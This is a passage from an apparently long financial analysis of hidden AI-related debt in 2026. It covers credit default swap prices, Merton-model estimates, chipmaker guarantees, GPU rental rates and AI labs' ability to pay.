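Amazon borrowed again in December, this time with convertible notes, which investors can exchange for shares or their value in cash. It agreed the terms of the $13 billion sale on 1 December and received the money on 4 December (Second Order by TKN, 2026, *Amazon closes a $13 billion convertible, due 2030*). The notes pay only 0.75% interest, which investors accept because they will also profit if Amazon's share price rises above about $341, 30% more than on the day of the sale.

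The convertible notes save Amazon less than their interest rate suggests. In July, Amazon paid 4.6% on ordinary three-year notes. At that rate, borrowing $13 billion would cost about $500 million a year more in interest than the convertible notes do, or roughly $1.5 billion more by the time they mature in January 2030. But Amazon also planned to spend almost $1.4 billion on contracts that reduce the cost to shareholders if its share price rises, which would use up most of the saving. An ordinary bond might have cost about as much overall, but Amazon would have had to sell it in the dollar market, where it had said in July that it had finished borrowing for the year.

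## What default insurance and credit models say about hidden debt

Bond spreads rise when investors fear a default, but also when companies sell more bonds than investors want. Credit default swaps (CDS) measure default risk more directly because they pay out only if a borrower fails to pay. Credit models can also be used as a check because they estimate the risk from a company's debts and share price, without using its bond prices.

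### How to read the price of default insurance

The loss that a CDS covers is smaller than the amount insured because bondholders usually get some of their money back after a default. Traders commonly assume that they recover 40% and lose 60%. If the seller charges just enough to break even on average, then roughly:

> yearly chance of default = yearly fee ÷ share of the money lost in a default

On 19 August, it cost 2.13% of the amount insured per year to insure Oracle's debt against default. Assuming bondholders would recover 40% of what they were owed, the seller of the insurance would cover the other 60%, so dividing the fee by 0.6 gives a default chance of about 3.6% a year. The same calculation gives about 0.9% for Alphabet, whose fee was 0.56%. If Oracle's bondholders would recover only 20%, each default would cost the seller more, and the same fee would imply a chance of 2.7%.

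The cost of insuring Oracle's debt against default has risen a good deal since August. Reuters' *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles* (2026) put it at 288 basis points in mid-October, twice its level at the start of the year. BriefTea's *Oracle debt insurance hits record high as shares slide* reported that it jumped 21 basis points on Friday 4 December to a record 385. Oracle's shares fell 7.8% after reports that OpenAI, which accounts for about half of Oracle's contracted future revenue, had missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by nearly 20%.

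The table converts recent prices into default chances, assuming a 40% recovery. The October prices come from 赵 (2026), in *2008年再现？*.

| Company | Date | Yearly fee, basis points | Implied chance of default in a year | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 19 August | 56 | 0.9% | 5% |
| Nvidia | October | 101 | 1.7% | 8% |
| Meta | October | 108 | 1.8% | 9% |
| SpaceX | October | 226 | 3.8% | 17% |
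| Oracle | 4 December | 385 | 6.4% | 28% |
| CoreWeave | 14 October | 1,117 | 19% | 64% |

Some of these prices are already out of date. *The Cost of Insuring SpaceX and Oracle Against Default* (Duprey, 2026) reports that the price of default insurance hit a record for Alphabet in October and for SpaceX in late November.

Insurance against a CoreWeave default is so expensive that buyers pay much of the price in advance. In October, insuring $10 million of the company's debt cost $1.82 million up front plus $125,000 a quarter. Gavan Nolan of S&P Global said that when the price is above 1,000 basis points, traders start to focus on how much bondholders would recover in a default.

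### Why the true odds are probably lower

CDS sellers charge more than their expected losses because a hyperscaler would most likely default in a slump, when the sellers would be losing money on other investments too. Dow Jones noted that less than 1% of the investment-grade market had defaulted in 26 years. If Alphabet's August CDS price covered only expected losses, it would imply almost that much default risk in a single year.

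Many buyers also have reasons to pay more for CDS than the chance of default justifies. Manish Kabra, a strategist at Société Générale, said that hedging hyperscaler shares with put options was extremely difficult and expensive. Some share investors therefore buy CDS instead, expecting their price to rise if AI shares fall. These investors can profit from that rise without a default, so they care less about whether the price matches the chance of one.

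Banks have a different motive. A bank that does a lot of business with Oracle may buy protection to stay within its own risk limits, even at a price it considers too high. Zhao reported that Morgan Stanley expected more of this "non-economic" demand. Its data show weekly trading in CDS on seven AI-related companies rising from less than $2 billion in July to more than $9 billion in September.

Thin trading can also distort prices. According to Goldman Sachs strategist Avishek Biswas, only $50 million to $100 million of CDS on a typical AI company traded each week in 2025, so a few large orders could move the price. By October the volume was several hundred million dollars a day. Thin trading should therefore explain less of Oracle's price in December than it did a year earlier, though prices could still move by 30 basis points in a day.

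Bond buyers and CDS sellers also seem to want similar compensation for Oracle's risk, which suggests that its CDS price doesn't just reflect conditions in the swap market. Oracle's bonds due in 2031 yielded 8.47% on 4 December. Subtracting the 3.85% cost of insurance leaves about 4.6%, close to what ten-year US government bonds paid in August. Even if half of the 3.85% were a risk premium, Oracle's chance of default would still be about 3% a year.

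### What guarantees did to Broadcom's and Nvidia's prices

Trading in default insurance on chipmakers rose roughly tenfold after those companies started to support their customers' borrowing. Miles McCarthy, a trader at Goldman Sachs, linked the rise to the guarantees and supplier finance that Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD were offering, which had led the market to start treating the chipmakers as borrowers.

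Nvidia's credit default swaps only began trading in November 2025. On 27 July, after reports of new AI deals, their price rose by as much as 14 basis points to about 82, the biggest one-day move so far, according to *Hyperscaler bond yields climb while Nvidia default insurance hits record* (Mark, 2026). The price reached a new record of 101 in October.

Broadcom's five-year CDS spread rose 28 basis points in the first three and a half weeks of August, more than Oracle's or SpaceX's, the Chinese news service Cailian Press reported. The yield on a Broadcom bond due in 2031 rose only about 14 basis points over the same period. Fear of default alone should have moved both by similar amounts, since both cover about five years. The gap suggests that demand for hedges caused a good part of the rise in the CDS spread, although the bond's yield also depends on government bond yields.

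Nolan said that the prices of these technology companies included a "complexity premium", an extra charge for financial ties that are hard to untangle (Cailian Press). Poorly understood guarantees can raise a company's borrowing costs in this way even if they never lead to a payment. The premium could shrink if Broadcom and Nvidia disclosed more about their guarantees.

### The Merton model

In 1974, the economist Robert Merton published a way to estimate a company's default risk from its balance sheet. It treats the company as a set of assets that its lenders and shareholders will divide on the day its debt falls due.

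Suppose a company has assets worth $1,000 billion and must repay $50 billion in five years. If the assets are then worth $1,200 billion, the lenders get their $50 billion and the shareholders keep $1,150 billion. If the assets are worth $30 billion, the company defaults and the lenders get the $30 billion. The shareholders get nothing, but they don't have to make up the other $20 billion.

The shareholders in effect hold a call option, the right to buy something at a fixed price. They can "buy" the assets by repaying the debt, and will do so only if the assets are worth more than the debt. The lenders have in effect sold a put option, because they bear the loss if the assets are worth less.

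This explains why shareholders and lenders can disagree about a risky investment. Suppose a company with $100 of assets and $80 of debt puts everything into a project that will leave it with either $150 or $50, with equal odds. The average value of its assets is still $100. But the shareholders' average payoff rises from $20 to $35, because they get either $70 or nothing, while the lenders' average falls from $80 to $65, because they get either $80 or $50. Karoui (2026) used the same logic in *What Would The Merton Model Say About AI Capital Spending?* to explain why hyperscaler shares had done well that spring while their bonds lagged the market.

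The model's main measure of safety is the distance to default:

> distance to default = [ln(assets ÷ debt) + (growth − volatility² ÷ 2) × years] ÷ (volatility × √years)

Here "ln" is the natural logarithm, growth is the assets' expected yearly growth rate, and volatility is how much their value typically swings in a year. The top of the fraction measures how far above the debt the assets are expected to be on the due date, and the bottom measures the size of a typical swing over the whole period. A distance of 2 means the assets would have to end up two standard deviations below their expected level before the company defaulted. More debt or higher volatility shortens the distance.

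Suppose the company above, with growth of 4% a year and volatility of 40%, has also signed leases worth $75 billion that don't yet appear on its balance sheet, and an analyst counts them as debt.

| | Reported debt only | With the leases |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | $50 billion | $125 billion |
| Distance to default | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Chance of default within five years | 0.09% | 1.8% |
| Spread that would cover the risk | 0.4 basis points | 9 basis points |

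The leases make default about 20 times as likely, but a lender charging a fair rate would add less than a tenth of a percentage point in interest. The example slightly overstates the risk because it leaves out the value of the data centres the company will be able to use.

A guarantee is harder to fit into the model than a lease, because the amount owed depends on how badly things go. Counting Broadcom's full $29 billion commitment as debt would raise its debt by 43% and, at 40% volatility, reduce its five-year distance to default by 0.4 standard deviations. That estimate would be too high in normal times, when Broadcom would probably owe nothing, but about right in a slump that left the chips almost worthless.

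### Allianz's test of eight companies

Allianz applied this approach to the five hyperscalers, Apple, Nvidia and SpaceX in September 2026. It used the Merton model and two related models. One was inspired by KMV, which compares a company's distance to default with how often similar companies have defaulted. The other, CreditGrades, allows for uncertainty about how far a company's assets can fall before it defaults.

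On reported debt alone, the companies looked safe. Their leverage, which in such models normally means debt as a share of the company's value, ranged from 0.2% to 6.8%. For most companies, the models roughly agreed with the market and the rating agencies. Meta came out weaker than its official rating because of its debt, and Oracle and SpaceX came out weaker than theirs because their shares were so volatile.

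Allianz then added the companies' off-balance-sheet commitments, which raised the average debt burden by nearly 150% and roughly quadrupled Microsoft's and Meta's. The companies' implied credit quality fell by one to two notches on average.

Those notches seem to be larger than the ones rating agencies use. In Allianz's examples, Microsoft falls from Aaa to A and Meta from Baa to Ba. On Moody's scale, going from Aaa to even the top of the A range takes four notches. Allianz was probably counting whole letter grades, which would make the drops much more serious than the word "notches" suggests. Meta's would take it from investment grade to junk. But the model rated Meta Baa before adding any commitments, while S&P rates it AA-, so the result depends heavily on how the model treats Meta's ordinary debt.

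Allianz's publications also give very different totals for the commitments. Its own summary gives more than $1 trillion. *KI-Ausbau lässt verdeckte Verpflichtungen großer Tech-Konzerne auf 2,6 Billionen US-Dollar steigen* (2026), a press release from ACREDIA and Allianz Trade about the same study, gives about $2.6 trillion, up from $573 billion a year earlier. The larger total probably includes more supply contracts. The 150% increase seems to fit the smaller total better, since Allianz described the leases alone as equivalent to 150% of debt.

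If so, the models left out much of what the companies had promised to buy. By November the European Central Bank had counted more than $4 trillion of AI commitments off the companies' books, according to *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The study also missed two of the largest guarantees, because Broadcom was not among the eight companies and Nvidia signed its $105 billion guarantee in August, after the mid-2026 accounts that Allianz used.

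### Why a sixfold rise can still be small

Allianz found that the average CDS price of the eight companies it studied had risen from about 22 basis points to about 50 in a year. Including the hidden commitments raised the models' average spread about sixfold. Allianz concluded that CDS prices had moved in the right direction but did not reflect the full size of the risk.

The paper's other results make the sixfold rise look less alarming. Counting the leases as debt added only about 10 basis points to the average model spread. If the leases account for the whole rise, the model spread must have risen from about 2 basis points to about 12. The market spread was already 50 basis points, about four times what the models suggested.

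Models of this kind have long produced spreads well below the market's for highly rated companies, partly because they assume that a company's value changes gradually and that its bonds are always easy to sell. A model spread below the market's therefore does not mean investors were overcharging. The models are more useful for showing which changes would hurt a company most.

Allianz tested the combined effect of a 10% fall in share prices, a 10-percentage-point rise in volatility and a 50% rise in debt. Distance to default fell by two standard deviations, but spreads rose by only about 20 basis points. The same shocks would add about 19 basis points to the spread of the made-up company above. The fall in share prices was mild, although Allianz called the scenario a severe repricing. Oracle lost 7.8% on 4 December alone, and Reuters reported that CoreWeave lost about a fifth of its value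 in little more than a day in October.

A deeper slump gives very different results. The next table shows the same made-up company in three situations.

| Value of assets | Volatility | Spread on $50 billion of debt | Spread with $75 billion of leases added | Effect of the leases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 billion | 40% | 0.4 basis points | 9 basis points | 9 basis points |
| $1,000 billion | 50% | 6 basis points | 48 basis points | 42 basis points |
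| $600 billion | 60% | 74 basis points | 260 basis points | 186 basis points |

The leases are the same size in every row. They add little to the company's cost of borrowing while it is worth many times what it owes, but almost two percentage points in the slump. An investor who had to sell a five-year bond at that point would lose nearly $80 more on every $1,000 because of the leases.

The top row offers some support for the view that the worry is overdone. Default is remote for the strongest hyperscalers, and the market already charges more than the models imply. Investors who expect AI revenue to keep growing, as John Lloyd of Janus Henderson does, have little reason to demand much extra for commitments the companies can easily afford.

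Those who think the risk is underpriced can point to the bottom row. Investors in August were earning a fixed spread set in fairly calm conditions, but the commitments will remain if conditions worsen. Allianz estimated that investors earned under 1% a year extra on five-year bonds and around 2% on ten-year bonds. If AI succeeds, most of the gains will go to shareholders. In Analist.nl's *Verborgen AI-schuldenberg vergroot risico voor Nederlands pensioengeld*, Johan Geeroms of Allianz Trade, the group's credit-insurance business, said the study did not predict that the companies would soon struggle to pay. He was more worried that bonds would quickly lose value if sentiment turned.

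Allianz also owns PIMCO, whose chief investment officer for core strategies, Mohit Mittal, thought a lot would have to go wrong for lenders to do badly. The two views are compatible because a fund that can hold its bonds to maturity mainly needs the companies to survive, while one that may have to sell early also needs spreads to stay low.

The average also hides large differences between the eight companies. Their implied credit quality ranged from the 97th percentile of US companies to the 2nd, with an average near the 62nd. A spread that is generous for the strongest company could be far too low for the weakest, even if both have signed the same kinds of leases.

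### What falling share valuations can tell bondholders

These models use share prices to help determine the value of a company's assets. Kabra at Société Générale looked for a link in market data by comparing changes in the hyperscalers' five-year CDS prices with changes in their forward price-earnings ratios, which divide a company's share price by its expected profit per share.

Kabra found a correlation of -0.29 between the two over roughly the past five years, Dow Jones reported in August. The correlation was -0.49 from October 2025, when Oracle's CDS first jumped. A correlation of -1 would mean that the two always moved in exactly opposite directions, and 0 would mean no consistent relationship. Kabra thought investors had become preoccupied with free cash flow and funding needs, and advised them to "Watch CDS, Not EPS" (earnings per share).

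The link strengthened but remained loose. The squared correlation, which is the share of the movement in one measure that a straight-line relationship with the other can account for, rose from about 8% to 24%, leaving about three-quarters unexplained. Kabra also started the shorter period at a moment of stress, which could make the change look larger than it would from another start date.

The correlation also does not show that worries about debt pushed share valuations down. The Merton model predicts a negative correlation even if shareholders ignore the debt, because a fall in share prices leaves lenders with a smaller equity cushion against losses. Bad news can also lower share prices and raise the cost of default insurance at the same time, as the reports about OpenAI's revenue did for Oracle in December. When shareholders use CDS as a hedge, a fall in share prices can itself raise the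 cost of default insurance.

The price-earnings ratio is another complication because it falls when expected profits rise faster than the share price, which would normally be good news for lenders. A better test would be to examine how CDS and shares moved just after a company disclosed a new guarantee. Even those moves could be hard to interpret. The reports that moved Nvidia's CDS in July revealed possible new liabilities, but they also pointed to hundreds of billions of dollars in future business.

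## When the guarantees would have to be paid

Broadcom or Nvidia would have to pay on a chip guarantee only if the customer stopped paying rent, nobody else would lease the chips for enough to cover the debt, and the chips sold for less than the SPV still owed its lenders.

A new tenant would have to pay enough rent to cover the SPV's debt payments. In the earlier example of a $12 billion chip purchase, the customer defaulted after two years, when the SPV still owed $6 billion on its senior notes. At 6% interest, the SPV would need about $2.4 billion over the next year to keep paying those lenders. A new tenant paying $2.5 billion a year would cover that, and the guarantor would owe nothing. If the best offer was $1.5 billion, the SPV would probably have to sell the chips. Each month without a tenant would leave the SPV about $200 million short.

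Some lenders depend on new contracts even if nobody defaults. Schmedders noted that one of CoreWeave's loans lasts about 24 months longer than the average customer contract behind it. CoreWeave will have to renew or replace those contracts before it has repaid the loan.

Of the Broadcom, Meta and Ohio guarantees, only Broadcom's could plausibly come due in 2027. The Ohio guarantee starts in 2028 at the earliest, and Meta can first decline to renew a lease in about 2032.

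### Cheap in a boom, expensive in a slump

The research firm CreditSights reportedly compared Nvidia's guarantee to selling a put option, much as Van Nieuwerburgh did with Meta's. The seller of a put normally collects a fee, but Nvidia mainly gets extra chip sales. According to Barclays research summarised by Longport, Nvidia also keeps a share of any chip rents above a preset hourly rate, so it earns more if the boom continues.

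CreditSights warned that such guarantees are procyclical, meaning they make booms bigger and busts worse. While AI is growing, guarantees cost almost nothing, so the chipmaker can easily give more and help customers buy more chips. In a slump, it has to pay on its old guarantees and will probably give fewer new ones, which cuts its sales further.

### Why linked risks matter

In the $12 billion example, the guarantor paid $1.2 billion if the chips sold for 40% of their cost and $4.2 billion if they sold for 15%. Suppose the lower price applies only in a slump. There is a 20% chance of a slump and a 5% chance that the customer defaults. If the two are unrelated, the expected cost is:

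> 5% × (80% × $1.2 billion + 20% × $4.2 billion) = $90 million

If every default happens in a slump, the guarantor always faces the larger bill:

> 5% × $4.2 billion = $210 million

The guarantee costs more than twice as much in the second case, even though the customer is no more likely to default. The risk is also harder to notice, because the customer never defaults in normal times and has a 25% chance of defaulting in a slump. A chipmaker that looked only at good years would conclude that its guarantees were free.

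Spreading guarantees across several customers reduces the guarantor's risk only if the customers don't all default together. With five such guarantees and unrelated defaults, the chance that all five default is about one in three million. If a single slump would ruin all five customers, the guarantor has a 5% chance of having to pay $21 billion.

Brian Gelfand of TCW worried about this kind of rare but severe loss and said lending against these guarantees was far more complicated than ordinary investment-grade lending.

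### Bank of America's estimate of Broadcom's losses

Bank of America's $42 billion loss estimate assumes that every customer on Broadcom's platform defaults in mid-2029, which the bank called unrealistic. If a quarter defaulted, the loss would be $10.5 billion. The bank expected Broadcom to have $85 billion of free cash flow left after dividends in 2027, enough to cover even the $42 billion loss in about six months, Wallstreetcn reported.

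A loss of $42 billion on $370 billion of guaranteed debt means that the chips would raise enough to repay about 89% of it.

The table applies the bank's price assumptions (a 20% fall each year and another 25% after a default) to one batch of chips, then shows what would happen if a default cut the price by 50% instead. It assumes senior notes pay for 85% of the chips, as in Broadcom's first deal, and the SPV repays them evenly over five years. All figures in the table are percentages of the chips' original cost.

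| Default after | Senior debt left | Resale price after a 25% cut | Broadcom pays | Resale price after a 50% cut | Broadcom pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 68% | 60% | 8% | 40% | 28% |
| 2 years | 51% | 48% | 3% | 32% | 19% |
| 3 years | 34% | 38% | Nothing | 26% | 8% |
| 4 years | 17% | 31% | Nothing | 20% | Nothing |

Under the bank's assumptions, the chips are worth nearly as much as the debt even in the early years, so Broadcom would lose little. But if a default halved the price, the chips would sell for a third less than the bank expects. Broadcom's loss across the whole platform would then rise from $42 billion to roughly $150 billion.

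The smaller estimate, $10.5 billion, is exactly a quarter of $42 billion, so the bank seems to assume that the chips would sell for the same price whether a quarter of customers defaulted or all of them did. If they all defaulted, up to 20 gigawatts of custom chips could be for sale at once, just after the companies most likely to want them had run out of money. The $10.5 billion estimate is reasonable for a few isolated defaults, but $42 billion is probably too low for a general collapse.

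### The case against alarm

John Lloyd of Janus Henderson thought it would take a collapse in token growth to trigger the guarantees, and he saw no sign of one. As long as people use more AI each year, somebody should want the chips even if one developer fails.

An SPV also usually repays its chip loans within about five years, so a slump has to come early to do much damage. In the table above, a default after four years costs Broadcom nothing, even if the default halves the chips' price. Supporters also expect demand for chips to exceed supply for several years, and note that the companies giving the guarantees have enough cash to absorb a loss.

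Barclays thought widespread defaults were unlikely. It argued that chipmakers, cloud companies and AI developers know a lot about one another's plans and have similar interests. It also noted that Nvidia's chips suit many kinds of work, so a cloud company could move them to another customer if demand weakened in one area.

Older chips have earned money for longer than many lenders expected. Nvidia says customers still rent its A100 chips after six years, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI chip financing*, and the company keeps updating their software. GMT8 Press reported that at the start of 2026, many customers with two- or three-year-old contracts for the H100, a later chip, were renewing at the original price, some until 2028.

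Newer chips have become more expensive to rent. The hourly rent for Nvidia's B200 rose from $6.38 to $8.92 in about three months, according to 中财网's *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026). At the higher rent, a cloud company could recover the cost of its chips in about nine months. If a customer had defaulted in early December 2026, an SPV that owned B200s could probably have found another customer to rent them at a good price, so Lloyd was right under the conditions at that time.

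### Chip rents slipped in November

Rents had already begun to fall from their peaks. The table uses data from Ornn, which tracks completed rental deals, as reported in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片* (SpaceX资讯, 2026). The peaks are calculated from the reported falls. The H200 is the oldest of the three chips and the B300 the newest.

| Nvidia chip | Hourly rent, late November | Recent peak | Fall from peak |
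|---|---|---|---|
| H200 | $6.53 | About $7.80, on 11 November | 16% |
| B200 | $9.07 | About $9.95, on 8 November | 9% |
| B300 | $10.87 | About $14.30, in mid-October | 24% |

Other sources report both rises and falls. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) also reported small gains for the H100 and H200 in the week to 28 November. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, found that contract rents for the B300 and the related GB300 fell by 10% in November, the first monthly drop on record for most contracts. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* explains that the firm compiles its index by surveying cloud companies and their customers. Its results can therefore differ from Ornn's.

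SemiAnalysis blamed new supply for the drop and saw no weakening in demand, according to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026). For most of 2026, AI labs and hyperscalers had tied up nearly all new chips in contracts of up to five years, so the few left for short-term rental were very expensive. More will be available in 2027. Nvidia and its partners are adding over 600 megawatts of capacity, mostly for leases of one to three years, and SpaceX is building up to three gigawatts. About 300 megawatts that foreign customers used to rent also has no tenant because of new US export rules.

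This explanation fits the table, because the newest chip fell the most. If customers were abandoning old chips, the H200 should have fallen further than the B300. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, said that rents were still rising sharply for large clusters with fast connections between chips, and falling mainly for clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips. Musk has a reason to say that because SpaceX rents out large clusters, but SpaceX was also trying to rent GB300s for itself.

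More chip supply could still hurt a guarantor. An SPV looking for a new tenant gets a lower rent when other owners are offering more chips, just as it does when customers have disappeared. JPMorgan estimated in June that chipmakers would ship 23.3 million AI chips in 2027, up from 16.3 million in 2026, according to Michael Parekh's *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (2026). 中财网 noted a related worry that chipmakers might produce more chips than data centres could install, leaving some chips with no income.

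自由時報's *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026) reports that Anthropic had decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, an older chip. SpaceX was already offering them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour each, 23% below the market rent. If the chips ran all year, the discount would cost SpaceX about $670 million. Anthropic had not defaulted, and demand for chips was still strong. An SPV that had to find a tenant quickly in a slump would probably have to accept a bigger discount.

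Some customers may have rented more servers than they needed. Brokers said a few AI start-ups were quietly trying to sublet servers, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*.

### More tokens, but slower growth in spending

Lloyd measured demand by token use, but AI companies' ability to pay their rent also depends on token prices. In the autumn of 2026, token use kept growing while prices fell steeply. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) attributed the fall to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. As a result, growth in AI spending slowed sharply. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, said the heaviest users were slowing their spending the most.

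Suppose an AI company sells $100 million of tokens a month and pays $60 million in rent. If its customers use 50% more tokens but the price halves, its revenue falls to $75 million. It can still pay the rent, but what it has left falls from $40 million to $15 million. If it needs more chips to serve the extra use, its rent will also rise. Parekh reported that Anthropic's token prices had fallen by 49% since late August while the rent on a B200 chip had risen by 48%.

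Falling prices are less worrying when they come from more efficient models or chips, because each chip can then produce more tokens. But efficiency can also reduce the number of chips an AI company needs. Axios pointed out that Nvidia's plan and similar deals assume that no AI lab will find a vastly more efficient method. If one did, token use could keep growing while older chips went unrented. Lloyd is right that a collapse in token use would be disastrous, but guarantors could have to pay even if token use doesn't collapse.

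### What a used chip is worth

A chip's resale price depends on how much rent it can still earn. If a chip earns the same rent for six years and is then worthless, it is worth about half its original cost after three years. If it lasts only four years, it is worth about a quarter. In the $12 billion example, the SPV still owes $4 billion after three years. The guarantor would pay nothing if the chips were worth half their cost, but $1 billion if they were worth a quarter.

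Lenders' estimates of a chip's value after three years vary much more widely than that, from 10% to 60% of its cost, according to the newsletter The Unicus Investor. The guarantor in the example would pay $2.8 billion at 10% and nothing at 60%.

*Collateralized Chip Obligations (CCOs)*, by lesbarclays, reports that earlier generations of chips lost roughly 55% to 70% of their value over three to four years, leaving them worth 30% to 45% of their original value. Bank of America assumed that if the customer defaulted, chips would sell for 38% of their cost after three years and 31% after four. The bank's crisis prices are therefore about the same as what earlier chips were worth without a crisis. Those chips are an imperfect guide because demand for older hardware has been unusually strong in 2026, but the bank left little room for a severe slump.

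SemiAnalysis found that lenders have few reliable ways to check estimates of used chips' value. Owners and customers negotiate rents privately, few good price indices exist, and nobody trades contracts that would show what investors expect a chip to be worth in three years. Most banks rely on a guarantee, or on a tenant with an investment-grade rating, because they don't yet understand the market well enough to judge the chips. Pinsent Masons noted that the estimates had not been tested over a full market cycle.

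Nearly all the available evidence is about Nvidia's chips, whereas Broadcom's guarantee covers custom TPUs. Google uses TPUs heavily and might take over some of Anthropic's. But far fewer companies could use TPUs than Nvidia's chips, so TPUs would probably lose more of their value in a forced sale.

### Can Anthropic and OpenAI keep paying?

Anthropic looked able to pay its rent for some time. It raised $81.3 billion in its November share sale and another $26 billion from private investors, including Microsoft and AMD, according to 中财网's *OpenAI收入增长停滞 Anthropic展现盈利潜力* (2026). The total exceeds the roughly $98 billion raised in the two big financings for its Broadcom chips. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 15%.

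Anthropic was also due to pay SpaceX $3.1 billion a month for computing capacity from December 2026, according to IT之家's *马斯克再谈SpaceX算力对外租赁，嘲讽对手是“伪超大规模厂商”* (2026). That comes to $9.3 billion a quarter, more than half of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. But Anthropic could cancel the agreement with 90 days' notice after early 2027, and its executives told analysts it would not last beyond the middle of that year. Musk disputed this and said Anthropic would probably want more.

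The short notice period helps Broadcom because, if Anthropic ran short of money, it could give up SpaceX's chips and keep paying for the ones Broadcom guarantees. But SpaceX would then have to find new customers for many chips, which would push down rents and make it harder to re-let the chips Broadcom guarantees if Anthropic later defaulted on them.

OpenAI was in a weaker position. Its annualised revenue, a yearly figure projected from recent sales, was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier. It expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, according to *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) put its operating loss for the latest quarter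 at $13.5 billion.

A person familiar with OpenAI's finances told Forlini that the company had $130 billion on its balance sheet, enough to last nearly three years at its 2026 rate of spending. OpenAI said its revenue from businesses had doubled in the third quarter on an annualised basis, and it planned to go public in 2027.

But OpenAI's commitments were growing. 中财网 reported that it had promised to buy about $750 billion of computing capacity by the end of 2029. Spread evenly over three years, that would be about $250 billion a year, five times its current revenue. OpenAI might be able to delay some of the payments, but it could hardly make them all without much faster growth or much more money from investors.

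Barclays expected AI labs' combined annualised revenue to pass $200 billion by the end of 2026. With OpenAI at $50 billion, the other labs would need more than $150 billion. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to $68 billion a year, so it would have had to grow extremely fast since then for the forecast to come true.

Broadcom could therefore have to pay on its guarantee for Anthropic sooner, but OpenAI's finances make Nvidia's Ohio guarantee look riskier. By the time that guarantee begins in 2028, OpenAI will probably either be growing fast again or have used up much of its cash.

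### Whether the guarantors could afford it

A slump that ruined Anthropic or OpenAI would also hurt the chipmakers. Schmedders noted that companies supplying the AI boom lost $4.2 trillion of market value between June and mid-November, even though demand for chips was still strong.

Bank of America tested what would happen if many of Broadcom's customers defaulted and Broadcom earned nothing from AI. Broadcom's debt would rise to about 2.2 times EBITDA in 2027 and 2028, compared with 0.4 times in 2028 if all went well. The bank thought this was still low enough for an investment-grade company. The test is a good answer to the worry that Broadcom's profits would fall just as its guarantees came due. But it appears to use the same optimistic resale prices as the $42 billion estimate, and it ends before the guarantees reach their expected peak in 2029.

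Nvidia depends more heavily on AI. In 2025 it made 88% of its revenue from data centres, and two customers accounted for 39% of the total, according to the venture investor Tunguz. He compared it with Lucent, a maker of telephone-network equipment that lent heavily to its customers before the telecoms crash of 2001. Lucent's two largest customers provided 23% of its revenue.

But Nvidia had far more cash coming in. Lucent had about $15 billion of customer financing in 2000, adjusted for inflation, and would have needed almost 50 years to cover it with that year's operating cash flow of $304 million. Tunguz put Nvidia's customer financing at $110 billion in 2025, but Nvidia generated $15.4 billion of operating cash flow in a single quarter. At that rate, it could have covered the financing in less than two years.

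By early December 2026, Nvidia had promised guarantees of up to $118 billion, 中财网 reported, slightly more than the roughly $106 billion of cash and securities it held in August. Those holdings could cover most of the total if every guarantee had to be paid in full, though any support Nvidia gives under the $500 billion financing plan would increase the amount it might owe.

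## Who holds AI debt and how losses could spread

If an AI company, its SPV and any guarantor all failed to pay, the debt's owners would bear the loss. No complete list of those owners exists, because many private lenders don't publish their loans. The best estimates instead sort the debt by type. One set, by Stefan Hepp at Chicago Booth, totals about $1.07 trillion, excluding future rent.

| Type of debt | Amount | Typical holders |
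|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' own bonds | $520 billion | Bond funds, insurers and pension funds |
| Project finance for data centres | $250 billion | Banks, private credit funds and insurers |
| Private credit | $200 billion | Funds that invest for pension plans, endowments and insurers |
| Infrastructure and asset-backed securities | $60 billion | Insurers and pension funds, mostly in the senior layers |
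| Loans secured on chips and other equipment | $35 billion | Private credit funds and other institutions |

The private credit figure is the least certain, because Hepp had to estimate it.

A few individual holdings are public. According to Schmedders, PIMCO's funds put $10 billion into debt for an Oracle data centre in April 2026, on top of the nearly $18 billion they had lent for Hyperion, and had sold about half of both by late October. Blackstone, Magnetar, Carlyle and the Canadian pension manager CDPQ took part in a $7.5 billion loan to CoreWeave. A Fidelity fund open to ordinary savers held about $40 million of CoreWeave's bonds in August, or 1.6% of its portfolio.

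Insurers have been among the biggest recent buyers of corporate bonds. The bank BNY holds securities for other institutions and can see what they buy. Its *Hyperscaler credit* (2026) found that insurers had added $18 billion of US investment-grade corporate bonds during the year and asset managers $12 billion, while foreign holders had cut theirs by about $1 billion. Those figures cover all companies' bonds, not just hyperscalers'. In the euro area, hyperscalers accounted for 15% of the growth in domestic investors' holdings of euro corporate bonds in the year to March. *Big tech, big debt*, a European Central Bank blog post by Duquerroy, Furtuna and colleagues (2026), reported that figure and strong demand from pension funds and insurers.

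The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure, according to the Federal Reserve's November report. That is much more than they could have lent for data centres, since Hepp puts all project finance at $250 billion. EconoTimes noted that the $1 trillion also includes exposure to large technology companies, private credit vehicles and utilities.

### Why index funds buy more from the biggest borrowers

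Many bond funds are passive, meaning they copy an index instead of choosing bonds. A company's weight in the index is its bonds' share of the index's total market value, so a company that borrows more gets a bigger weight.

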